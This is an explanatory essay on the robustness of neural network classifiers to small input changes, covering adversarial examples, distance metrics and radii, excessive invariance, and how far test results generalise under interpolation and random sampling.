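# Robustness to small input changes and what neural network test results can show

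## What does it mean for a neural network to be robust at an input?

A neural network is robust at an input if small changes to that input leave its output the same, or nearly the same. Most research on robustness concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because many accurate classifiers lack it. Someone with access to such a network can make it put a photograph in another class by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Engineers who must show that a car or an aircraft is safe therefore need to know how much their test results show about inputs they haven't tested. They can test the network on only a finite number of inputs, and in use it will receive others that are similar but not identical.

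A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats the network as a graph of simple operations. Each node multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a training set, a collection of correctly labelled inputs. Developers then run the trained network on a test set of labelled inputs not used in training. The network's clean accuracy is the share of these unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly.

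We can't prove an image classifier correct the way we can a sorting program, because nobody can write down mathematically what makes an image show a cat. Albarghouthi explains that we therefore have to verify partial properties instead. Robustness is the most studied of these because it makes sense for almost any task.

In *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) start from the observation that the methods in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, are not sufficient for systems built on machine learning. They define robustness as the indifference of the output to slight changes of the input, relative to some metric, at the given data samples. They argue that if a network lacks robustness, test data lose their significance because each sample represents only a small range of inputs. The definition can stand even if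 this inference fails, but it must be made more specific before anyone can check it on an actual network.

### The definition

Write f(x) for the label that the network assigns to an input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The rule that measures this distance is the metric. Then:

f is robust at x with radius r if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

The inputs x′ within the radius form the ball around x. Much of the literature uses one of two metrics. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the input values. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value, so a radius of 0.03 allows every value in the image to change at once, each by up to 0.03. The definition works with any metric and radius, though some may suit a given task better than others.

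The definition requires every point in the ball to get the same label. With real-valued inputs the ball contains infinitely many points, so no finite number of trials can prove that they all do. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used the definition with the L-infinity distance and wrote a program that either proves that no point in the ball gets a different label or returns one that does. They tried it on a prototype network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and selects one of five advisories, such as a strong left turn. They checked five radii at each of five arbitrarily chosen inputs. For two of the inputs, the program found a point within 0.05 that got a different advisory and proved that there was none within 0.025. For the other three, it proved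 that there was none even within 0.1. The radius within which the advisory stays the same can therefore differ considerably between inputs to one network, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the acceptable radius would have to be set separately for each input. They also noted that earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which in their view could not rule out faulty behaviour between the simulated cases.

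### A linear example

The largest radius at which the definition holds is hard to compute for most networks, but for a linear classifier it takes one division. Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and a single score, s(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each input value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sign of the score determines the class, so the label changes when the score crosses zero. Suppose also that there are 3,072 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the score at some image x is 1.

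In Euclidean distance, the largest radius equals the distance from x to the plane on which the score is zero, as *DeepFool* (2015) sets out, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to the plane. That distance is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the list of weights:

- length of the weights: 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.554
- radius: 1 ÷ 0.554 = 1.80

Now allow every input value to change by up to ε. The most damaging choice lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Every such change takes 0.01 × ε off the score, and there are 3,072 of them:

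- loss of score: 0.01 × 3,072 × ε = 30.72 × ε
- radius: 1 ÷ 30.72 = 0.033

Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.033 is about 8/255, or eight brightness levels per value, which is hard to see. The two radii here describe the same altered image, because a change of 0.033 in each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 0.033 × √3,072, or about 1.8. This calculation ignores the fact that colour values cannot go below 0 or above 1. Changing a single value across its whole range would lower the score by only 0.01, so it would take at least 100 such changes to reach zero.

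### How researchers found adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the image, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign that label while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. The exact solution is too hard to compute for a deep network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation algorithm. For every network and every sample they studied, the search found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named these images adversarial examples. One illustration shows altered photographs of various things, all of which AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled as ostriches.

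Szegedy and colleagues found that high accuracy on unaltered images did not make a network robust on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. One small network got 1.64% of the test digits wrong. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors in the same network. Separately trained networks, some of them trained on a different half of the data, also misclassified many of the altered images, so the fault could not be an accident of one training run.

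Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the result comes from the largely linear behavior of deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Their argument generalizes the second division above. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, a change of ε in each input value can move the score by ε × m × n, so for a fixed ε the effect grows with the number of input values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same score of 1 and weights of 0.01 give a radius of 0.0007, down from 0.033. That is about a sixth of one brightness step.

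Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual building blocks, which designers choose because they are easy to train, keep them close enough to linear for the same sum to work. They tested this with a shortcut that would be exact for a linear model. It finds the direction in which changing each input value increases the network's error, then moves every value by ε in that direction. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate of a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible on these images, but people can still read the digits easily.

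The success of such a crude method is good evidence for the linear account, but it does not rule out other causes. Goodfellow and colleagues also saw reason for hope, because a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that keeps its score constant near each training example and still tells the examples apart. However, ordinary training does not encourage the network to learn such a function.

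### Labels, scores and correct answers

In the linear example, the score moves with every change to the image, while the label stays the same until the score reaches zero. Whether the output is "indifferent" therefore depends on whether one looks at the score or the label. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) distinguished several definitions of robustness that different training methods target, often implicitly. In the table, s(x) is the network's scores at x, and y is the correct label.

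| Property at x | Requirement for every x′ in the ball |
|---|---|
| Unchanged label | f(x′) = f(x) |
| Classification robustness | f(x′) = y |
| Standard robustness | the scores s(x′) and s(x) differ by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | the scores s(x′) and s(x) differ by at most L × d(x, x′) |

The Lipschitz condition limits the rate at which the scores change. In the linear example, L is 0.554 for Euclidean distance, the same number used to compute the radius of 1.80. A network that meets the condition within radius r also has standard robustness with δ = L × r, because no point in the ball is more than r from its center. Standard robustness does not imply the Lipschitz condition, because it allows the scores to jump by up to δ between arbitrarily close inputs, which no fixed L allows.

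Neither condition on the scores guarantees by itself that the label stays the same. If a network scores two classes at 0.51 and 0.49, lowering the first score by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 changes its prediction. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, the same changes can be as large as 0.4 without affecting the prediction. If each score can change by at most δ, the label stays the same whenever the highest score leads by more than 2δ, because at worst that score falls by δ and another rises by δ.

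Casadio and colleagues also found that the same network can be robust at every test image under one definition and at none under another. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and used a verification program to check each property at the test images. One network, trained to meet the Lipschitz condition, had standard robustness at 100% of the images, kept the correct label throughout the ball at 34%, and met the Lipschitz condition itself at none. For a network with ordinary training, the figures were 0.5%, 1.5% and 0%. These percentages depend on the chosen r, δ and L, and the networks had a single hidden layer of 100 nodes, so the results are no guide to larger systems.

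There are still good reasons to prefer a condition on the scores. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed that an input may lie close to the border between two classes, where a small change should be able to alter the label. Instead of requiring an identical label, they proposed requiring only that no class's confidence jump by more than a stated amount, which they thought was better. In *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) criticize many methods for still ignoring the network's confidence, and add variants that take it into account. When the network is a classifier, the label version seems the natural reading of Schwalbe and Schels's claim, since a test of a classifier records whether the label is right or wrong. For a network that outputs a steering angle,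 the claim would need a limit on how much the output can change.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

All these definitions concern one input at a time, so the literature calls the property they define local robustness. Global robustness, in its plain form, requires the network to be robust at every possible input, and no useful classifier meets that requirement.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the set of inputs at which a class has the highest score that class's decision region, and a decision boundary separates one region from the next. If we gradually turn one image into another that the network labels differently, in steps shorter than r, the label must change at some step. The inputs just before and just after that step are within r of each other but have different labels, so the network is not robust with radius r at either. The same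 argument works for any smaller radius, because we can take smaller steps, so only a network that assigns the same label to everything can be robust with the same radius at every input.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, state this result for all classifiers that take real-valued inputs and use more than one label, and conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That conclusion is too broad here, because the proof rules out only a guarantee of robustness at every possible input. Schwalbe and Schels ask for robustness at the given data samples, which may all lie well away from a boundary. However, a network that is robust at each of its test inputs can still receive an input in use at which it is not robust.

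The distances between data points also limit how large the radius can be. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a network is robust with radius r at two inputs that it labels differently, the inputs must be more than 2r apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within r of both inputs and need both labels.

Researchers have weakened the definition of global robustness so that networks can satisfy it. In Katz and colleagues' version, any two inputs within a chosen region that lie close together must receive similar confidences, which is possible even when the inputs are on opposite sides of a decision boundary. This is much harder to prove than local robustness because the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. In 2017 their program could check local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global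 robustness only for networks of a few dozen. Leino and colleagues instead add an output that means "no prediction", which the classifier gives near every boundary so that no two inputs within r of each other get different real labels. A network that always abstains would satisfy this definition, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how often the network answers correctly. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness in the literature.

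### Robust is not the same as right

The requirement f(x′) = f(x) does not involve the true label, so a network can be robust at an input it misclassifies. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input for any radius, but its clean accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

Casadio and colleagues think robustness and correctness should be kept separate during training. If a penalty for lack of robustness depends on the correct label, it also penalizes a network that is robust but wrong, and the developer can't tell how much weight each aim receives. For someone reading test results, the combination matters. Strictly, an adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is close to a correctly classified input and has the same true label. Formal work often drops the condition on the true label, as Izza and Marques-Silva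 do when they count any input in the ball that the network labels differently. This is harmless only if the ball is small enough that the true label is the same throughout.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the network has classification robustness, meaning that it classifies them correctly throughout the ball. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and keeps the right label throughout the ball for 600 of those. For 20 of the other 50, it keeps a wrong label throughout the ball. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%, while the bare definition of robustness holds at 62% of the images. With a radius of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. As the radius grows, robust accuracy can only stay level or fall, since each larger ball contains the smaller one. Readers can see this in *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial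 for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties for a verifier. They check up to 500 digit images one by one and count how many still pass as the radius increases.

An exact figure requires a proof for each image that passes. Leino and colleagues report such a figure for MNIST, where their method certified correct answers on 63% of the digits within a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Many published figures come instead from attacks, which are programs that search the ball for a wrong answer. If an attack finds one, the image fails. If it finds none, it may have missed one, so the share of images that survive an attack can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. Random sampling is a particularly weak search. When Casadio and colleagues drew random points from the balls, every point satisfied standard robustness, and they set the method aside as deceptive.

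## Which input changes should count as small?

Calling a network robust at an image has no definite meaning without a metric and a radius. Schwalbe and Schels leave both open, but the choice can change whether a network counts as robust. The linear classifier in the example above keeps its label when any single input value changes across its whole range, so it is robust if we measure a change by how many values it alters. But the classifier can lose the label when all 3,072 values change by 0.034, which makes it fragile if we measure by the largest change to any value.

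### Three distances between images

Most research measures input changes with L-p distances. An L-p distance is computed by raising the size of the change in each input value to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. L2 is Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the distance, called L-infinity, equals the largest change. L0 is the number of pixels that differ by any amount.

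For color images of 32 by 32 pixels, a common L-infinity limit is 8/255, which means each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most 8/255. Changing every value by that amount gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, which gives a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73. A Euclidean limit of 1.74 therefore allows both changes, while the L-infinity limit allows only the first.

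| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A picture with a black left half and a white right half shifts by one pixel | 32 | 9.80 | 1 |

The shift in the last row would hardly matter to a person, yet its Euclidean distance is more than five times as large as that of either other change. Radii also aren't comparable between image sizes. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing each value by up to 8/255 can produce a Euclidean distance of up to 12.2.

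### The true label has to stay the same

A network's answer should stay the same only where the right answer does not change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make this exact by imagining an oracle that gives every image its true label. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class. If the radius of the ball around x is below ε*(x), a network that changes its answer inside the ball makes an error. If the radius is above ε*(x), the ball contains an image with a different true label, and a network that keeps its correct answer for x throughout the ball gets that image wrong.

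Nobody can compute ε*(x) for a photograph, and it differs from image to image, but experiments usually apply one radius to a whole dataset. Researchers often justify that radius by saying that people can't see the change, which is doubtful at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes trials in which observers recognised altered images as altered more than half the time from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. However, the change doesn't have to be invisible. It only has to leave the correct label the same, as adding grain to a photograph of a horse does.

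### How far apart are images with different labels?

One can at least measure how close a dataset's classes come to each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of the classes in the larger ImageNet collection). For every training image and every test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, in L-infinity distance. For each dataset, the table gives the smallest distance from a training image and the smallest from a test image. The last column is half the smaller of the two.

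| Dataset | Usual radius in experiments | Training to training | Test to training | Half the separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues first excluded three SVHN images and a handful of Restricted ImageNet images that were very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels.

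Leino and colleagues proved that no network can be right throughout the balls around the closest pair of images from different classes if the radius is larger than half the distance between them. Conversely, Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is accurate on them and robust with radius r. An image that moves by less than r stays within r of its own class, and it remains more than r from every other class because it started at least 2r away. To show that real networks can represent such a classifier, they trained some with access to the test images and reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. This result doesn't show how to find such a network without the test images.

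*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses these figures to put r at three to seven times the radius commonly used in robustness studies. In Yang and colleagues' paper, however, that range describes the full separation, 2r, so r is only 1.5 times the usual radius for SVHN and 3.4 times for CIFAR-10.

Half the separation is an upper limit on the radius but a poor guide to the best one. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested it as a training radius, and its CIFAR-10 networks reached their best overall accuracy at less than a fifth of that value. Some datasets have no useful separation. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found examples with very similar features but different labels in five of the thirteen datasets it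 examined.

A more basic limitation is that Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in the datasets. An image outside the datasets may be closer and have a different true label. Someone with an image editor might turn a 3 into a 5 with a much smaller change than the distance from that 3 to the nearest 5 in the dataset.

### Networks that are too stable

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied how robust networks classify such images. One of their examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Few small changes push a pixel across that threshold, so the classifier is very robust in L-infinity distance. But an image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after this step, and the classifier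 must then give both the same answer. This failure to change the answer when the true class changes is called excessive invariance.

Tramèr and colleagues, the same five researchers, extended the experiments. Their program took an MNIST digit, searched the training set for the digit of another class that came closest to it after a small rotation or shift, and altered the first digit towards the second as far as the radius allowed. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label, which happened for 21 of 100 digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and for 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the success rate at 0.4 was 88%.

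The true label can change even when the radius is below half the separation. In the first of these results, it changed inside the ball for about a fifth of the digits at a radius of 0.3, which is below 0.37, half the separation of MNIST.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the digits whose label had changed. Among digits altered by 0.3, a network with ordinary training agreed with the new human label on 33%. Another network had adversarial training, meaning that it learned from images altered by up to 0.3 to make it fail. It agreed with the new label on none of the digits. These percentages come from about twenty digits, but the researchers found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on alterations of 0.3 or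 more.

Another network in the tests came with a proof that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits, it returns the test label for every image within 0.4 of the original. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label for images where that label is no longer right.

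A network like this can do well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the collection lacks most of the images on which excessive invariance would show. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels. In general, this number should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it. A network that relies on it can have high clean and robust accuracy while using the wrong evidence. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, though at large radii the networks still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

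MNIST was the only dataset on which anyone could then train networks to be robust at such large radii, but even the usual 8/255 on colour photographs can alter an image so much that it no longer fits its label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 network withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 images on which it failed. By the researchers' criterion, 727 of these no longer fitted their label. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network.

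The 727 images make up about 7% of the test set, and the changes to them were less than a third of the 27/255 that separation would permit. The exact share is uncertain because all three people who classified the images belonged to the research team. They scored about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which suggests that the attack caused most of the difficulty. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed these images from the test, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%. Some of the failures counted by the standard benchmark are therefore cases where the network responded correctly to a change in the picture.

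### The case against pixel distances

Smaller radii would not satisfy critics of pixel distances, who argue that no radius is right because these distances don't follow what people regard as similar. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift can be almost invisible yet very large in any L-p distance, while removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the L-p distance is small. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested this by having participants alter images in different ways until the change became just noticeable. Under the usual pixel distances, that point came at different distances for different kinds of change, which would not happen if people judged similarity by one of those distances.

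Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph. They then added random noise to the original photograph, with the same Euclidean length as the first change, and the noise was imperceptible. A network that is robust at that radius must give both altered images the same label as the original, even though one of them now shows a pineapple. The same conflict arises whenever an image x is closer to an image of another class than to some image of its own class. Any radius large enough to include all the harmless changes to x then also includes a change of class.

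They also prove that a distance without this fault would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could store one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example. The result rules out a perfect distance, but a better one than L2 or L-infinity could still exist.

### Perceptual distances, transformations and requirements

Some measures of image change come from research on human vision. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses two, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS. CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours on a scale where a value below 1 is generally imperceptible and a value above 2 is visible at a glance. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and compares the patterns of activity inside it, which matches human judgements better than older formulas do. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property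 of the Answer* (2026), an attack at 8/255 had a mean LPIPS distance of 0.067 from the original images. Cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, and saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. So a small crop counts as a small change under LPIPS, but often not under pixel distances. However, LPIPS depends on a neural network (AlexNet in the 2020 paper), so an attacker may be able to fool it as well.

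Another approach is to name the transformation and limit its parameters, for example to a rotation of up to five degrees or a shift of up to two pixels. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 calls robustness to such geometric changes spatial robustness, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*. An engineer can compare a five-degree limit with how far a camera might rotate in its mounting, which is hard to do with a per-pixel limit of 8/255. Testers still need to check that the transformation preserves the true label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for geometric masks laid over photographs. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply. The drawback of this approach is that the guarantee covers only the listed transformations.

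The data can also set the size of the region. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups the labelled inputs into clusters and keeps splitting any cluster that contains more than one label. A verification program then checks whether the network gives the same answer throughout each cluster. This avoids requiring the same answer on both sides of a boundary between classes. But it assumes that no other class occurs in the gaps between a cluster's data points, and the edited digits show how that assumption can fail.

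*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from written requirements instead of a distance. One example is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Nobody can express "in the same lane" as a range of pixel values, because lanes, vehicles and lighting vary so much. The paper therefore adapts an image generator to produce many different scenes that meet the condition, runs the network on them and checks whether the car would accelerate. It tries this with 23 requirements on four datasets. The method tests what the engineer cares about, but it checks only a sample of scenes, so it can't prove that the network always meets the requirement, and the quality of the sample depends on the generator.

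### What pixel distances are still good for

Many researchers who use pixel distances accept most of these criticisms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced attacks for the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances, states that no metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls these distances inadequate measures of perception but defends them as a simple setting from which to work towards realistic ones. Jacobsen and colleagues themselves call robustness to changes that are small in pixel distance "a useful benchmark task".

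Distance measures such as L-infinity have strong practical advantages. Two laboratories that use an L-infinity limit of 8/255 are checking the same set of images for a given original. The distance takes almost no time to compute, which matters because an attack may need it thousands of times. An L-infinity ball also sets a lower and an upper limit on each input value, and verification programs can handle such limits directly. Nobody has a comparable description of a set such as all pictures of a car in the same lane.

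Pixel robustness may also bring networks closer to human vision in general. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the two are correlated. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two ImageNet networks, both adversarially trained at 4/255, chose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick one of the two classes. The four networks used to make the images each agreed with people about half the time, but their average had to be near 50% because every answer matched one network and not the other. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

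Pixel distances are most defensible as a minimum requirement. If a change is too faint to alter the true label, a network that changes its answer is wrong under any theory of similarity. This reasoning requires a radius below ε*(x), and 8/255 meets that condition for most CIFAR-10 images but not all. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting robust accuracy as a curve over many radii, so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice of radius. Readers still need to know the radius at which true labels begin to change, because beyond it a higher curve can mean a worse network. A network that passes at every radius up to that point may still fail when the image shifts sideways by one pixel.

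## Why would a correct test answer show less when the network is not robust?

Suppose engineers have chosen a metric, and a radius small enough to leave the true label unchanged. They give the network a test image and it answers correctly. Schwalbe and Schels claim that this answer shows less if the network is not robust at that image. We can write out their reasoning as three premises and a conclusion:

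1. Engineers can test only a tiny share of the inputs that a network may receive.
2. A test result for one input gives information about an untested input only if there is reason to expect the network to treat the two alike.
3. If the network is not robust at the tested input, some input very close to it gets a different answer, so the reason to expect the same treatment runs out a short distance from the sample.
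4. Therefore each test of a non-robust network gives information about only a small range of inputs, and the test data as a whole show little about use.

The premise about the number of inputs is safe. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, quote a very conservative lower limit of 10^400 for the number of 1,200 by 1,200 pixel photographs that a camera could take. The premise about robustness follows almost directly from the definition. The weak premise is that a test gives information about an untested input only if the network treats the tested and untested inputs alike, because random sampling gives such information even if the network treats neighbouring inputs differently. The conclusion is therefore wrong when the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs, but under certain conditions it holds when the inputs in use are slightly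 altered versions of the kind tested.

### Testing at points and filling the gaps

Engineers often test a physical device at a few points and interpolate between them. Suppose the output of a temperature sensor changes by at most 0.02 volts per degree, and someone takes eleven measurements, one every 10 degrees from 0 to 100. Every temperature in that range is within 5 degrees of a measured one, so the output at any untested temperature is within 0.1 volts of one of the eleven measured values.

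Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that a system described by continuous functions can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. Digital devices built before the computer were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test every one. Software has far too many states for that, and its functions are not continuous either.

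In *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990) argued that tests of analogue devices rely on an assumption that fails for software: a device that works at two nearby points also works between them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise argued that nobody can use continuity to validate software. They attributed software failures to specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than to some identifiable stress becoming too great.

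Later work qualified this contrast. In *Continuity in Software Systems*, Hamlet (2002) pointed out that many programs have to be discontinuous because their tasks are, and that it makes no sense to blame their failures on discontinuity. Image classification is one such task, since the right answer must change somewhere between a cat and a dog. But Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman showed in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* that many everyday programs are continuous. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on their work, says that testing relies on the assumption that the gaps between tested values carry little risk.

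Neural networks don't fit neatly on either side. Their usual building blocks are continuous functions, so their scores are continuous too, but the label jumps when a different score becomes the highest. Continuity guarantees only that a small enough change in the input has a small effect on the scores, and it doesn't specify how small the change must be. In the linear example above, changing each input value by 0.033 takes the score from 1 to 0, even though the score is continuous. To interpolate between tests, an engineer needs a limit on how steep the function is, and tests that are close enough together given that limit. Robustness provides the equivalent for labels, because the label at the tested point then holds throughout the ball.

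Whether the balls can cover all the inputs between the test points depends on the number of input values. The collision-avoidance network that Katz and colleagues analysed takes five. If each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 spans a tenth of each input's range, so 10^5 = 100,000 balls cover every possible input. A correct answer at the centre of each ball, with a proof that it holds throughout the ball, would prove the network correct on every input. Balls that cross the border between two advisories would need splitting into smaller ones, but the method could work.

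A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With a radius of 8/255, it takes 16 balls to span the range of each value, so covering all possible images would take 16^3,072 balls, or about 10^3,699. Most of these images look like noise and no camera would produce them, but nobody can list the ones that matter. Even if a network were robust at every test image, almost all possible images would lie outside the tested balls. So if interpolation were the only way to learn from tests, tests of image classifiers would show very little, whether or not the networks were robust.

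### What a random sample shows

Randomly chosen test inputs can be used to estimate how often a network is correct without assuming that it gives similar answers to similar inputs. In the same way, an opinion pollster can estimate an election result from a few thousand randomly chosen voters without assuming that next-door neighbours vote alike.

Suppose the developers have finished the network, and then draw n test inputs independently, each kind of input with the same probability as in use. Let p be the network's error rate in use and p̂ its error rate on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability that the two differ by t or more:

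P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

- t = √(ln 40 ÷ 2n)
- with n = 10,000: t = √(3.689 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0136

A network that gets 9,500 of 10,000 random test inputs right has an error rate in use between 3.6% and 6.4%, at 95% confidence. The calculation uses only the numbers of tests and correct answers, so it gives the same interval whether the network is robust at every test input or has an adversarial example next to each one.

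A random sample includes adversarial examples roughly in proportion to how often they occur in use. If they made up 10% of the inputs in use, they would make up about 10% of the sample, and the network's errors on them would be counted in the estimated error rate, p̂. If finding them takes a search program, they are presumably rare among ordinary inputs and add little to the error rate.

A classifier can be perfect and still fail the definition of robustness almost everywhere. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, consider points drawn at random from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. A point belongs to class A if its first coordinate is positive and to class B if it is negative. They show that the first coordinate is further than 1/n^(1/4) from zero for at most a fraction 1/√n of the points. For n = 3,072, at least 98% of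 the points therefore lie within 0.134 of the border between the classes. A classifier that applies the true rule makes no mistakes, yet at a radius of 0.14 it is not robust at those points. The nearby points that it labels differently do have different true labels, so none of them is an adversarial example in the strict sense. Still, a tester would be wrong to discount the classifier's perfect results for lack of robustness.

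Littlewood and Strigini rejected interpolation between test results because software could not be assumed to behave continuously, but they held that statistical methods can often predict its reliability accurately if the test cases are statistically representative of use. They added that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody at the time could use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

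### When the test images are not a random sample

The sampling argument depends on conditions that many tests of neural networks violate. For example, the test inputs must be independent. Ten thousand video frames from a single drive are far less informative than ten thousand from separate drives, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. The developers also must not have used the test results to choose or adjust the network. If they retrain it after finding failures, they have a new network and need new tests. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini argue that repairing software can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired software seems to be to run it for a long time without failure.

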